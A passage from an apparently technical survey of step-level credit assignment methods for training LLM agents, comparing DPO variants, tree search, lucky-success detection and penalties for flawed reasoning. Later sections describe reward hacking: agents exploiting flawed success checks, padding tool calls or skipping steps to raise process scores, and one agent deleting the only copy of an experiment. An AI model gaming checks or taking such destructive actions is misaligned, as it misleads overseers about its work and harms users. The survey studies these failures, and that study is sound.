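The two losses therefore push the model in the same direction at the first step. Anything the contrast adds must come from later steps, or from choosing the most probable mistake instead of a random one.

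Agentic-DPO doesn't check whether the rejected action is worse than the expert's. An expert might search for "hair growth treatment 3pc" and the agent for "three-piece hair growth set". Both searches could find the product, but training would make the agent's version less likely. The pairs also cover only situations in the expert's episodes, so the agent gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

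A PRM can evaluate each action. Step-DPO, first developed for mathematical reasoning, is based on such evaluations. In the version that Li and colleagues built for agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores actions from 0 to 1. Correct code counts for 35% of the score and relevance to the task for 25%. The other 40% depends on how well the action follows from earlier steps, how well it uses the available information and how well reasoned it is.

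The PRM scores an action before its consequences are known, so a sensible-looking search that will return nothing can still score well. Step-DPO raised accuracy on the easiest GAIA questions from 46.2% to 53.3%, but left it at 34.6% on the middle level and 8.3% on the hardest. Li and colleagues conclude that the PRM is less accurate on complex reasoning. The middle-level result supports this better than the hardest-level result, because the hardest level has only 12 questions and 8.3% is one correct answer.

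### Repeated sampling and tree search

An early way to base the preference on results was iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), which Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, tested on Llama-2-7B. IPR follows an expert's episode turn by turn. At each turn, the agent reads the expert's history, takes its own action and plays on to the end. A fixed copy of the agent also plays on five times from the expert's action and five times from the agent's. The average final reward estimates each action's value:

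$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,\qquad N=5$$

IPR makes a pair when the agent's action scores lower than the expert's by more than a set margin and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward than the expert's. Each pair includes everything from that turn onwards, so later turns still share the credit or blame. Training combines these pairs with whole-episode DPO and imitation.

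IPR scored 71.3 on WebShop and ETO scored 67.4. On new ALFWorld tasks, IPR scored 74.7 and ETO scored 72.4. Each score is from the method's best round. These results are now dated, and IPR's procedure takes a lot of compute. A ten-turn expert episode requires about 100 continuations, five from each of two actions at every turn.

*Agent Q*, by Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), used Monte Carlo tree search, a search method used in game-playing programs, to explore actions on websites. On each page, a language model proposes several actions. The search tries one, continues to the end of the task and records the result for every action along the way. It then favours actions that have led to good results or that it has rarely tried. Because successes are rare, a language model also rates the proposed actions. A weighted combination of each action's average result and its rating determines the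 preferred action for DPO on each page.

On a live restaurant-booking site, this raised the success rate of Llama-3 70B from 18.6% to 81.7% after one day of data collection. With search also switched on during use, the rate reached 95.4%. The baseline model had no training on the site, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the preference pairs from the effect of practice on the site. The search also has to undo actions, which Putta and colleagues acknowledge isn't always possible online. They also warn about mistakes in sensitive settings such as bank transfers.

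### Critical step optimization

Li and colleagues wanted evidence from completed episodes without sampling repeatedly at every turn. Their method, critical step optimization (CSO), works as follows:

1. An 8-billion-parameter agent, already trained by imitation, attempts its training tasks. The team keeps only the failed episodes.
2. At each turn of a failed episode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions.
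3. The same Claude model, now acting as the PRM, scores the original action and the alternatives. A turn remains a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. Each high-scoring alternative replaces the original action in a separate branch, and the 8-billion-parameter agent plays on to the end.
5. If a branch reaches the correct answer, its alternative becomes the preferred action and the original becomes the rejected one.

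The team then used DPO to train the agent on these single actions. They repeated the whole procedure for up to two rounds, collecting new failures from the updated agent.

The agent finishes each branch itself because Claude might recover from a poor alternative, or set up a situation that only a stronger model could complete. When the agent finishes a branch, it shows that it can make use of the new action at least once.

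The table compares training methods on GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 text-only GAIA questions, and XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 tasks that require long web searches.

| Training | GAIA-Text-103 | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.9% | 23.0% |
| ETO | 38.9% | 22.0% |
| Step-DPO | 38.9% | 25.0% |
| IPR | 44.6% | 24.0% |
| CSO | 49.5% | 29.0% |

CSO leads IPR by about five questions on each benchmark. Either gap alone could easily be noise, but it is encouraging that CSO leads on both. Its lead over imitation on GAIA is about 14 questions, which is harder to dismiss as noise. Li and colleagues built the competing methods themselves. They describe their IPR baseline as matching turns in successful episodes with turns in failed ones, so it may differ from the original procedure.

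In a second comparison, the team tested the two filters separately, using either branch results alone or the PRM's scores alone.

| How the team selected pairs | Pairs | GAIA-Text-103 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM and successful branch | 671 | 49.5% |
| Successful branch only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| PRM only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Requiring a successful branch removed about five in six of the pairs the PRM favoured. The agent trained on the remaining 671 pairs answered about six more questions correctly than the one trained on all 4,126. Dropping the PRM lowered the score by only about one question, so its main benefit is to reduce the number of branches the agent has to play. Data collection took about 168 million tokens per round, compared with 141 million for Step-DPO and 212 million for ETO.

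In a CSO pair, Claude wrote the preferred action and the agent wrote the rejected one. The agent could therefore lower its loss by learning Claude's phrasing, as it could with ETO's pairs of expert and agent episodes. Li and colleagues kept the same critical turns but changed who wrote the actions. Training on pairs written entirely by Claude gave 46.6%, and training on pairs written entirely by the agent gave 42.7%. Both results are well above imitation (35.9%), so phrasing can't explain the whole gain.

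Copying a stronger model may explain more of the improvement. The team didn't test training the agent only to imitate the 671 preferred actions, which would have shown how much the contrast with rejected actions contributes. The best available evidence on this comes from the pairs written entirely by the agent. Training on them helped it answer about seven more questions correctly without giving it any of Claude's actions to copy, though Claude's scores had helped to choose the turns.

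### Sibling actions with executable checks

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs without a stronger model or a PRM. It uses simulated tool environments, such as stock and order systems, that a program can restore to any saved state. Each task comes with code that checks the final state and the agent's actions, for example to confirm that a reminder is set for the requested time.

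The team first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,395 successful episodes. This model then played a main episode with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The system saved the environment's state at up to ten points. It later restored each state, sampled two alternatives to the original action from the same model, and let the model continue greedily from each alternative to the end. If one of the three actions passed the checks and another failed, the two could form a pair.

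All branches start from the main episode and none branches again, so each task yields at most $1+10\times2=21$ completed episodes. A tree that kept branching would grow much faster. The procedure produced 1,150 pairs. The preferred and rejected actions averaged 68 and 70 tokens, so DPO had little chance to learn a preference based on length. Both actions in a pair also had the same author, which avoids the problem of differences in phrasing.

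| Stage | τ²-bench | BFCL v4 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| After imitation | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| After DPO on 1,150 pairs | 88.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and MCP-Atlas tests agents on real tool servers. DPO added 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points on the three benchmarks, less than a tenth of the total improvement on each. The gain on MCP-Atlas amounts to three of the 89 tasks.

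The gains were also uneven. On τ²-bench, the retail score rose by 6.1 points and the telecom score didn't change. On BFCL, nearly all the improvement came from tasks where the user leaves out a necessary detail; the score on those rose by 8.0 points. The score on tasks where a necessary tool is missing fell by 1.5 points, but that is only about three tasks out of 200 and may be noise. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their pairs with whole-episode pairs or with more imitation, so the results support adding this stage but don't isolate the benefit of working at single turns.

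### How chance can verify a turn

Li and colleagues call a turn verified when an alternative action leads to success after the original led to failure. A single success is weak evidence that the action made the difference. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time from some state, whatever it does next. If it plays five alternatives once each, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.8^5\approx0.67$$

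Two thirds of such turns would therefore look decisive, although changing the action made no difference.

About 16% of the CSO pairs that the PRM favoured led to success, which doesn't rule this out. Assuming each pair stands for one branch, an agent that succeeds on 16% of retries would produce the same rate even if no alternative helped. CSO lacks a control that replays the original action as often as the alternatives.

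The higher GAIA score suggests that the verified pairs are more useful than the unverified ones, but the choice of tasks could also explain it. Selecting successful branches also selects tasks that the agent can sometimes finish, and those may be good training tasks whichever turn the pair comes from.

Chance pairs harm the two methods differently. In CSO, they always favour Claude's action, so they don't cancel out. Many may still lead to sensible preferences, because the PRM had rated Claude's action higher. In Davinci-Tool, either the original action or an alternative can succeed, so chance pairs should mostly add noise.

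Even with greedy continuation, which makes a branch repeatable, a small change in an action's wording can still change the rest of the episode. If the outcomes of three equally good actions behave like independent draws with a 20% success rate, some will succeed and others fail 48% of the time ($1-0.8^3-0.2^3$), and the turn will appear to matter.

Errors in the success check create more chance pairs. Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, but the check accepts 5% of failures. Five alternatives will then produce at least one apparent success 23% of the time. If an alternative reliably exploits the check, its branch will pass every time, so repeating it won't reveal the mistake.

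Repeated continuations help separate useful actions from lucky ones. In the following table, an alternative must succeed in at least half of its continuations. An irrelevant alternative leaves the success rate at 20%, and a useful one raises it to 60%.

| Continuations per alternative | A useful alternative passes | At least one of five irrelevant alternatives passes | Continuations per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
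| 1 | 60% | 67% | 5 |
| 5 | 68% | 26% | 25 |
| 10 | 83% | 15% | 50 |
| 20 | 87% | 1.3% | 100 |

Running 20 continuations instead of one almost eliminates the false discoveries, but takes 20 times as much compute. Developers also have to replay the original action unless they already know its success rate.

Playing every alternative once and repeating only those that succeed takes fewer continuations. If each repeated alternative gets four more continuations and must succeed in at least two, an irrelevant turn passes 17% of the time and uses nine continuations on average. Both figures are lower than when every alternative gets five continuations. But a useful alternative now passes only 49% of the time, because many fail on their first try. That may be a good trade when failed episodes are plentiful and completing them takes a lot of compute.

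IPR's five continuations offer less protection than they seem to, because the result depends heavily on the margin. Suppose the agent's action and the expert's are equally good, and each leads to success half the time. With the margin of 0.5 that Xiong and colleagues used for ALFWorld, the agent's action would appear worse by more than the margin about 5% of the time. With their WebShop margin of 0.01, this would happen 38% of the time under the same pass-or-fail reward. Also requiring the agent's own attempt to fail would halve both figures.

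### Keeping several successful actions

Several actions can be right from the same state. A shopping agent that finds nothing suitable on the first page of results could refine the search or open the next page. Ordinary DPO can train the agent to prefer each of these to a blind purchase, but it has no target for dividing probability between them, and the agent may come to rely on just one.

Direct Diversity Optimization, which Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed, sets such a target. The method restores up to five points in a successful episode. At each point, a stronger model proposes up to three different actions and plays each one to the end. Let $S^+$ be the set of actions that succeeded, including the original. The target probability of action $j$ within this set is

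$$q(j)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{h\in S^+}\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid s)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the successful actions keep their original proportions, and with $\alpha=0$ they become equally likely. The team used $\alpha=0.5$. Suppose the reference model refines the search 80% of the time, opens the next page 5% of the time and buys an item without checking it 15% of the time, and only the first two actions succeed. Refining the search is then 16 times as likely as opening the next page. With $\alpha=0.5$, the target ratio is the square root of that, or 4 to 1.

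For two successful actions $u$ and $v$, let $m_\theta$ be the change in their log odds since the start of training, and let $m^*$ be the change needed to reach the target. Here $m^*=\log4-\log16\approx-1.39$. The loss is

$$-p^*\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)-(1-p^*)\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta m_\theta)\big),\qquad p^*=\sigma(\beta m^*)$$

This loss is lowest when $m_\theta=m^*$, so training pulls the odds towards 4 to 1 and not beyond. For a successful action paired with a failed one, $p^*$ is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

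Ko and colleagues tested the method on WebShop and two sets of simple games. The last column shows the number of distinct successful routes as a share of all attempts.

| Training | WebShop success | Average success, three tests | Distinct successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 26% | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 26% | 68% | 0.31 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 36% | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO slightly increased average success but reduced the number of routes, while the new method increased both. On WebShop, the gain was five tasks out of 50. When one action in a successful game episode was replaced with a different valid one, the agent recovered 75.2% of the time after the new training and 69.7% after DPO.

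The method gives probability to any action that passes the check, including a lucky one or an exploit. If opening the next page in the example were an exploit, the target would raise that action's share of the passing actions from 6% to 20%. Developers therefore need a more reliable check when they try to preserve rare successes.

### When a website can't be restored

Without restored states, developers can look for the first point where a successful and a failed episode diverge, and pair the two actions taken there. Ko and colleagues compared this method with restored branches in their two sets of games, using the same DPO loss for both. Agents trained by imitation alone had success rates of 82% and 90%. Training on restored branches raised these to 84% and 94%, while training on first divergences lowered them to 76% and 78%.

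One likely reason is where the pairs fall in an episode. Of the first-divergence pairs, 79% came from the first fifth of an episode, while 56% of the restored pairs came from the second half. After an early divergence, many later choices can decide the outcome, but all the credit in the pair goes to the first choice.

For tasks that only involve reading, such as GAIA's research questions, developers can often continue from a saved text history, because reading a page doesn't usually change it. CSO relies on this when it branches on web-search tasks. Restoring the text doesn't undo a purchase, booking or message, so for tasks that involve these, developers can train on a self-contained copy of the site, as WebArena provides, or branch only before the first action that they can't undo. Where neither is possible, they can use Agentic-DPO, which never executes the alternatives and so can't show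 whether they would have worked.

Another option is to match similar turns from separate attempts. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) let an agent attempt each question four times. They choose the best and worst attempts, mainly by whether the answer was correct. An algorithm then matches turns in the two attempts that have similar actions, tools and recorded memory, keeping the turns in order. They train the agent with DPO on both the matched turns and the whole attempts.

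Adding the matched turns raised accuracy on GAIA from 21.3% to 36.2%, and giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranked incorrectly raised it to 41.7%. However, the preference still comes from the final answer, so a good search in the worse attempt can become a rejected action. The matched turns also have different histories, whose values don't cancel as they do for two actions from the same state. And because the matching favours turns with the same action and tool, it can miss the most informative comparison, in which the agent made different choices from similar positions.

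Ko and colleagues suggest using a learned simulator, or searching logs for different actions taken in comparable situations, though they tested neither. Developers could replay a turn in a simulator as often as they liked, but this would only reduce random error. If the simulator wrongly predicted that an action would work, every replay could repeat the mistake.

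## Separating lucky successes from sound ones

Training uses any episode that passes the success check as an example to follow, however the agent reached the result. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that in imitation training every response in an episode becomes a target, so the agent is also trained to reproduce any invented reasoning or repeated commands that came before a correct final patch. Developers who want to train only on sound successes therefore have to grade the episodes that passed.

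### Comparing a run with other successful runs

AgentLens, the system that Sahoo and colleagues used to find lucky passes among coding agents, grades runs by fixed rules, without calling a language model. It first labels the purpose of each step. Searching and reading count as exploration, editing source code as implementation, running tests as verification, and planning or bookkeeping as orchestration. The label also depends on earlier steps. Reading a file is usually exploration, but reading a file that the agent has already edited is verification. To test the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. The rules matched 93.8% of the labels on which these annotators agreed.

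AgentLens then merges five other passing runs on the same task into a reference graph. Steps that do the same thing, such as searching for the same function with different tools, become one point in the graph. The graph branches where the runs took different approaches, so each path through it is one known way to solve the task.

A new run gets a score out of 100. The score depends on how much of the graph the run covers, whether it does things in a similar order, and how steadily it moves from exploring to editing to testing. AgentLens measures this steadiness, called coherence, as

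$$\text{coherence}=\frac{F}{F+B}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

where $F$ is the number of forward moves between stages, $B$ is the number of backward moves, $r$ is the number of blind retries and $T$ is the total number of transitions between steps. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries in 12 transitions scores $0.75\times0.67$, or about 0.5. A run that goes straight from exploring to editing to testing scores 1.

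Passing the tests adds 10 points to a run's score. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run lucky if it scores below 47, solid from 47 up to 70, and ideal at 70 or above. Of the 1,136 passing SWE-bench runs, 10.7% were lucky, 69.1% solid and 20.2% ideal. The lucky rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. It was 18.7% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't simply fall as models improve.

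### What the lucky label covers

AgentLens sorts the 122 lucky runs into five categories, again by rule.

| Category | Runs | Share of lucky runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force: repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 34.4% | 35.6 |
| Incomplete fix that passes the tests | 41 | 33.6% | 12.1 |
| Short fix with no verification | 19 | 15.6% | 3.2 |
| Different but valid approach | 15 | 12.3% | 15.5 |
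| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | 50.4 |

The brute-force runs fit the usual idea of luck best, since on average nearly half of each run was wasted. The incomplete fixes are closer to false passes, because partial work passed the tests. In one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce a bug in a Python library but never edited the library's source file, yet the run counted as solved. Either the original code passed the tests or the log missed an edit. But AgentLens classifies a fix as incomplete mainly because it overlaps little with the reference graph, and nobody checked all 41 patches by hand, so some may be complete but unusual fixes.

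The 15 divergent runs may not be lucky. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored only 37 because its solution differed from those in the graph. Leaving out this category lowers the lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%. If the incomplete fixes are false passes, only 66 runs remain (5.8%). Some of these are also doubtful examples of luck. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 short, unverified fixes, and a strong model may not need luck to correct an easy bug at the first attempt.

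The cutoffs are conventions too. The lower one began as the threshold that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study. Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up and applied it to a different score, and they never calibrated it on runs that people had judged lucky. The upper cutoff is a reporting choice. The lucky rate fell to 8.3% when the team rebuilt the graphs from a different selection of passing runs. The graphs can also contain lucky runs, and removing these raised the rate to 9.2%.

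A more basic problem is that AgentLens measures how orderly a run was, whereas luck in the discussion of credit assignment was about how likely the same behaviour is to succeed again. A messy method might work nine times in ten, and an agent that copied a published fix could look orderly. Some signs of disorder were also more common in ideal runs than in lucky ones. The agent repeatedly broke and repaired its work in 48% of ideal runs, compared with 18% of lucky ones, partly because ideal runs tended to be longer and more thorough. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which runs to inspect than as the only basis for discarding them.

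### Fine-tuning on orderly and disorderly successes

Sahoo and colleagues didn't train a model on their labels. They write that to measure the benefit, developers would need to fine-tune one copy of a model on high-scoring passing runs and another copy on the same number of randomly chosen passing runs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, using a different score. Their score combines seven measures from a run's log, including whether the agent narrows its work to fewer files, whether its actions match its stated intentions, and whether it changes approach after an error.

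The team scored 155,144 passing runs by a large Qwen coding model. From the 38,382 that met its length and data requirements, it took the 1,024 highest-scoring runs, the 1,024 lowest-scoring and a random 1,024. The three sets had a similar mix of tasks, and their runs averaged about the same number of tokens. The team then fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the highest-scoring runs did better than the other two on SWE-bench Verified, the human-validated part of SWE-bench.

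This is good evidence that some successful runs are more useful for training than others, but it doesn't show that fine distinctions between them matter. An obvious fault, such as a repeated failing command or no real edit, appeared in 64.3% of the lowest-scoring runs, 13.6% of the randomly chosen ones and 1.0% of the highest-scoring ones. A simple filter for such faults might have produced much of the benefit.

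Selecting runs by score can also make the training data too uniform. One measure passed Li, Liu and colleagues' statistical tests, but when it was included, 99.9% of the top thousand runs showed the same behaviour pattern, so they left it out. A model trained on that selection would have seen almost no other pattern, even though every run had succeeded.

### A penalty that grows as the model improves

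Online RL can also keep a flawed success but give it less reward. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in mathematical reasoning, where a model can reach the right answer by guessing or by skipping a step it can't justify. In three language models, 20–40% of correct answers contained at least one invalid step. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary rewards, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

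The team then tried treating flawed successes as failures. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up well ahead of the one trained with ordinary rewards. Rewarding flawed successes seems to help while a model can rarely solve a problem properly, because it still moves the model towards the right result. Later it seems to hold the model back, because guessing gets the same reward as reasoning.

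FAPO, short for flawed-aware policy optimization, makes the change from encouragement to discouragement automatic. A separate model checks each correct answer for an invalid step. A sound answer then earns 1, a flawed but correct one earns 0, and a wrong one earns −1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of a group's attempts that are sound and $\beta$ the share that are wrong. The group's average reward is $\alpha-\beta$, so GRPO gives each flawed answer the credit

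$$\text{Adv}_{\text{flawed}}=\frac{0-(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Flawed answers become more likely while wrong answers outnumber sound ones, and less likely once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. The following table shows the credit in two groups of eight attempts.

| Group | Method | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
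|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Ordinary GRPO | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | FAPO | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Ordinary GRPO | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The change happens separately for each problem, so a model can learn from flawed answers on hard problems while unlearning them on easy ones.

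The checker has to be fast enough to read every correct answer during training. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model, using error locations labelled by the larger Qwen3-32B. The smaller model earned a reward for the right verdict, with a deduction that grew with the distance between the step it blamed and the labelled error. The deduction discouraged it from guessing that an answer was flawed without finding the flaw. On a test set, 87.5% of the answers it flagged were really flawed, and it caught 91.4% of the flawed answers. Before this training, it caught nearly all of them but was right only 69.4% of the time, because it objected to trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions.

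The table compares a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary rewards to the same model trained with FAPO. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Measure | Ordinary rewards | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 38.9% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 51.0% | 53.1% |
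| AIME 2024, flawed share of correct answers | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025, flawed share of correct answers | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond, flawed share of correct answers | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-32B judged the flaws in this table, and its labels had also trained the checker, so the model might have learned to avoid or hide whatever Qwen3-32B marks as a flaw. Human reviewers read 20 correct answers per test from each model and found flaws in 15 of 60 after ordinary training and 9 of 60 after FAPO. This gives some reassurance because the difference is in the same direction as in the table, though the sample is small.

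A stricter penalty worked better still. On the 7-billion-parameter model, average performance was 32.1 with ordinary rewards, 36.8 when flawed answers earned 0, and 39.6 when they earned −1/3. At −1/3, training begins to discourage flawed answers once there is one sound answer for every two wrong ones. Flawed answers therefore seem to help only early in training.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues suggest extending FAPO to agents but haven't tested it on them. An agent's steps will be harder to check than steps in algebra. A reader can usually see from the text alone that a line of algebra is invalid, but judging an agent's action often depends on what the agent could have known about the website or code at the time.

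### Rewarding actions that execute

One easily observed sign of a poor process is a failed action, which the environment reports. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) first tested whether these failures do lasting harm. They paused ALFWorld episodes, inserted up to three failed actions with their error messages into the text history, and let the agent continue from the same state. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Inserting neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less. An agent that succeeds after failed actions has therefore taken an avoidable risk, even if those actions changed nothing in the environment.

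Their training method, tool-feedback advantage shaping, calculates two kinds of credit for each episode. One is the usual GRPO credit for success. The other applies the same formula to the share of the episode's tool calls that executed without an error. The method then mixes the two with a weight $w$:

$$\text{Adv}=(1-w)\,\text{Adv}^{\text{success}}+w\,\text{Adv}^{\text{tool}}$$

The tool credit, unlike the success credit, still ranks attempts when all of them succeed or all fail, so the model can learn to prefer a clean success to a messy one. Every turn in an episode gets the same credit, including failed actions in an otherwise clean run.

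The method had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of model and environment tested, beating training on success alone by 3.3 to 10 points. The table gives average success rates on ALFWorld over three training runs. The middle row shows a variant that adds the tool score to the success reward before normalising, instead of normalising each separately.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
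| Success reward only | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| Success and tool scores in one reward | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Tool-feedback advantage shaping | 24.2% | 41.4% |

The larger model's ten-point gain is much bigger than the variation between runs, but the baseline it was compared with had learned almost nothing. The untrained model already succeeded 31.4% of the time, and training lasted only 23 updates. The GRPO agents in the earlier ALFWorld comparison reached 77.6%, though in a different set-up. The tool credit may help most when attempts at the same task often all fail, so that success alone gives the model little to learn from.

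The choice of weight also affects how much training favours a messy success over a clean failure. Suppose half of a group's attempts succeed, and half of the successes and half of the failures are clean. Every credit is then either +1 or −1. With $w=0.17$, the value used for ALFWorld, a messy success gets +0.66 and a clean failure gets −0.66. With $w=0.5$, the value used in the other two environments, both get zero, so training doesn't favour the messy success. Wang, An and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they gave the tool credit too much weight.

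### Finding the first mistake

An action can execute without error and still be a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in runs by coding, command-line and scientific agents. They defined a mistake as a decision that was wrong on the evidence then available and led away from a solution. In 343 of the 2,518 runs, the agent made a mistake but still solved the task. These runs were about 30% of the solved runs, nearly three times the rate of lucky successes that AgentLens found, though the definitions and tasks differ.

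Many of these runs may be good training examples. Coding agents often notice their mistakes only when a test fails, and then repair them. Discarding every run with a mistake would remove the examples that teach this useful skill of responding to a failing test. In other solved runs, the agent did serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Such cases were rare. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

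General-purpose models are poor at finding the first mistake in a failed run. The best of six located it exactly in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that labels every step of a run as correct or incorrect. They first trained it to imitate written analyses of 1,904 runs. Gemini 3 Flash could see the human labels when it wrote these analyses, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels.

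Scout then trained with GRPO. For a run that contains mistakes, 70% of the reward is the product $R_c R_i$, where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The other 30% depends on whether Scout gives the right verdict on the whole run. The product matters because most steps are correct. Approving every step makes the product zero, whereas the average of the two shares would still be one half.

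The team tested Scout by letting it choose the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, a set of biology tasks unlike any in Scout's training. The gain was largest on Terminal-Bench, probably because most of the training data came from command-line runs.

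These results show that Scout can recognise attempts that will pass, but not that it can tell a sound success from a lucky one, because the team counted any passing attempt as a good choice. The team also didn't use Scout to train an agent. Rahman and colleagues propose using its step labels as a training reward, but about 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake for such a reward to penalise.

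### Drop, down-weight, penalise or keep

Developers should drop false passes whenever they can identify them. Whether to drop real successes with a weak process depends mainly on how many better examples exist. The table shows how many tasks would supply at least one example for imitation if an agent attempts each task eight times and 30% of its successes are flawed.

| Success rate per attempt | Tasks with any success | Tasks with a sound success |
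|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 25% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 97% |

At a 50% success rate, dropping the flawed successes removes almost none of the tasks the agent has solved. At 5%, it removes about a quarter of them, and the loss could be larger because flaws are more common on hard problems. This is the strongest argument for keeping lucky successes, and FAPO's early results support it. But false passes also make up their largest share of accepted episodes on hard tasks, so developers should check these rare successes more carefully before keeping them.

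In imitation learning, developers can compromise by giving lucky runs less weight. They could count a lucky run half as much as a sound one, or include it only when the task has no sound run. They could also keep its poor turns in the history but exclude them from the loss, so that the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This resembles the training on recoveries from expert errors described earlier, but it needs reliable labels for individual turns, which even the best general-purpose models can't yet provide. In online RL, a penalty like FAPO's is more attractive because it adjusts automatically to the mix of attempts on each task.

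Once a process score affects the reward, however, the model can learn to raise the score without improving the process. Ding, Zhang and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model for the share of its steps that came before the first detected error. The model learned to skip the steps it was uncertain about, which produced the jumps in reasoning that the reward was meant to prevent. Its performance rose early and then stalled.

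The agent scores have similar weaknesses. An episode with two failed tool calls out of ten has a tool score of 0.8, and adding ten pointless but valid calls raises it to 0.9. AgentLens counts running a test as verification even if the test has nothing to do with the edit. The most heavily weighted measure in Li, Liu and colleagues' score rises when the text the tools return becomes more repetitive, so an agent could get the maximum value by printing a single repeated character three times in a row.

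FAPO's default rewards limit the harm from checker errors, because a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however the checker rates the reasoning. A model that exploits the checker can get a flawed success rewarded as a sound one, but it can't get a failure rewarded as a success. Tool-feedback advantage shaping doesn't guarantee that correct answers stay ahead of wrong ones at high weights.

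Filtering finished runs by score is safer than using the score as a reward, because the agent that produced the runs had no incentive to raise it. This protection weakens if developers repeat the cycle, because each round trains the next agent on the highest-scoring runs, including any that scored well for the wrong reasons. After several rounds, such runs could become common even though the score was never part of a reward.

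## Whether the training teaches agents to exploit the environment

Runs that pass because of a flaw in the success check can also become more common over repeated rounds of training. For such an exploit to become established, the agent has to try it, the check has to accept it, and training has to make it more likely. Many checks have flaws that an agent can exploit, such as answer files it can read and tests that a useless program can pass. Training methods differ mainly in how an exploit first gets into the data.

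Imitation copies any exploit in its episodes, including one that the student model would never have tried. Offline preference training, such as DPO on a fixed collection, can favour an exploit only if it turned up in the sampled attempts. If no attempt bought from the padded listing, no pair can prefer that purchase. DPO might still make the purchase slightly more likely by accident, because lowering the probability of both episodes in a pair raises the probability of others. Methods that collect new attempts between rounds, such as ETO and CSO, give the agent more chances to find an exploit.

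Online RL gives agents the most chances to learn an exploit. Suppose an agent uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. A fixed collection of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing it. One pass of online RL over 3,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each, produces 28,000 attempts and has a 94% chance. If the first use is rewarded, the agent becomes more likely to use the exploit again.

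The exploit then spreads faster when honest attempts pass less often. In the shopping example, each round of fresh attempts and filtering multiplied the odds of one action over another by the ratio of their success rates. The table applies the same rule to an exploit that always passes and starts at 1% of attempts.

| Honest attempts that pass | Rounds until most attempts use the exploit |
|---|---|
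| 10% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 44 |

Real training would also improve the honest attempts, so the exploit would spread more slowly. It would spread faster if it made up a larger share of attempts at the start. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly shows, in a simple mathematical model, that the solution RL reaches can depend on which strategies the model explores first.

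### A few exploits in the imitation data

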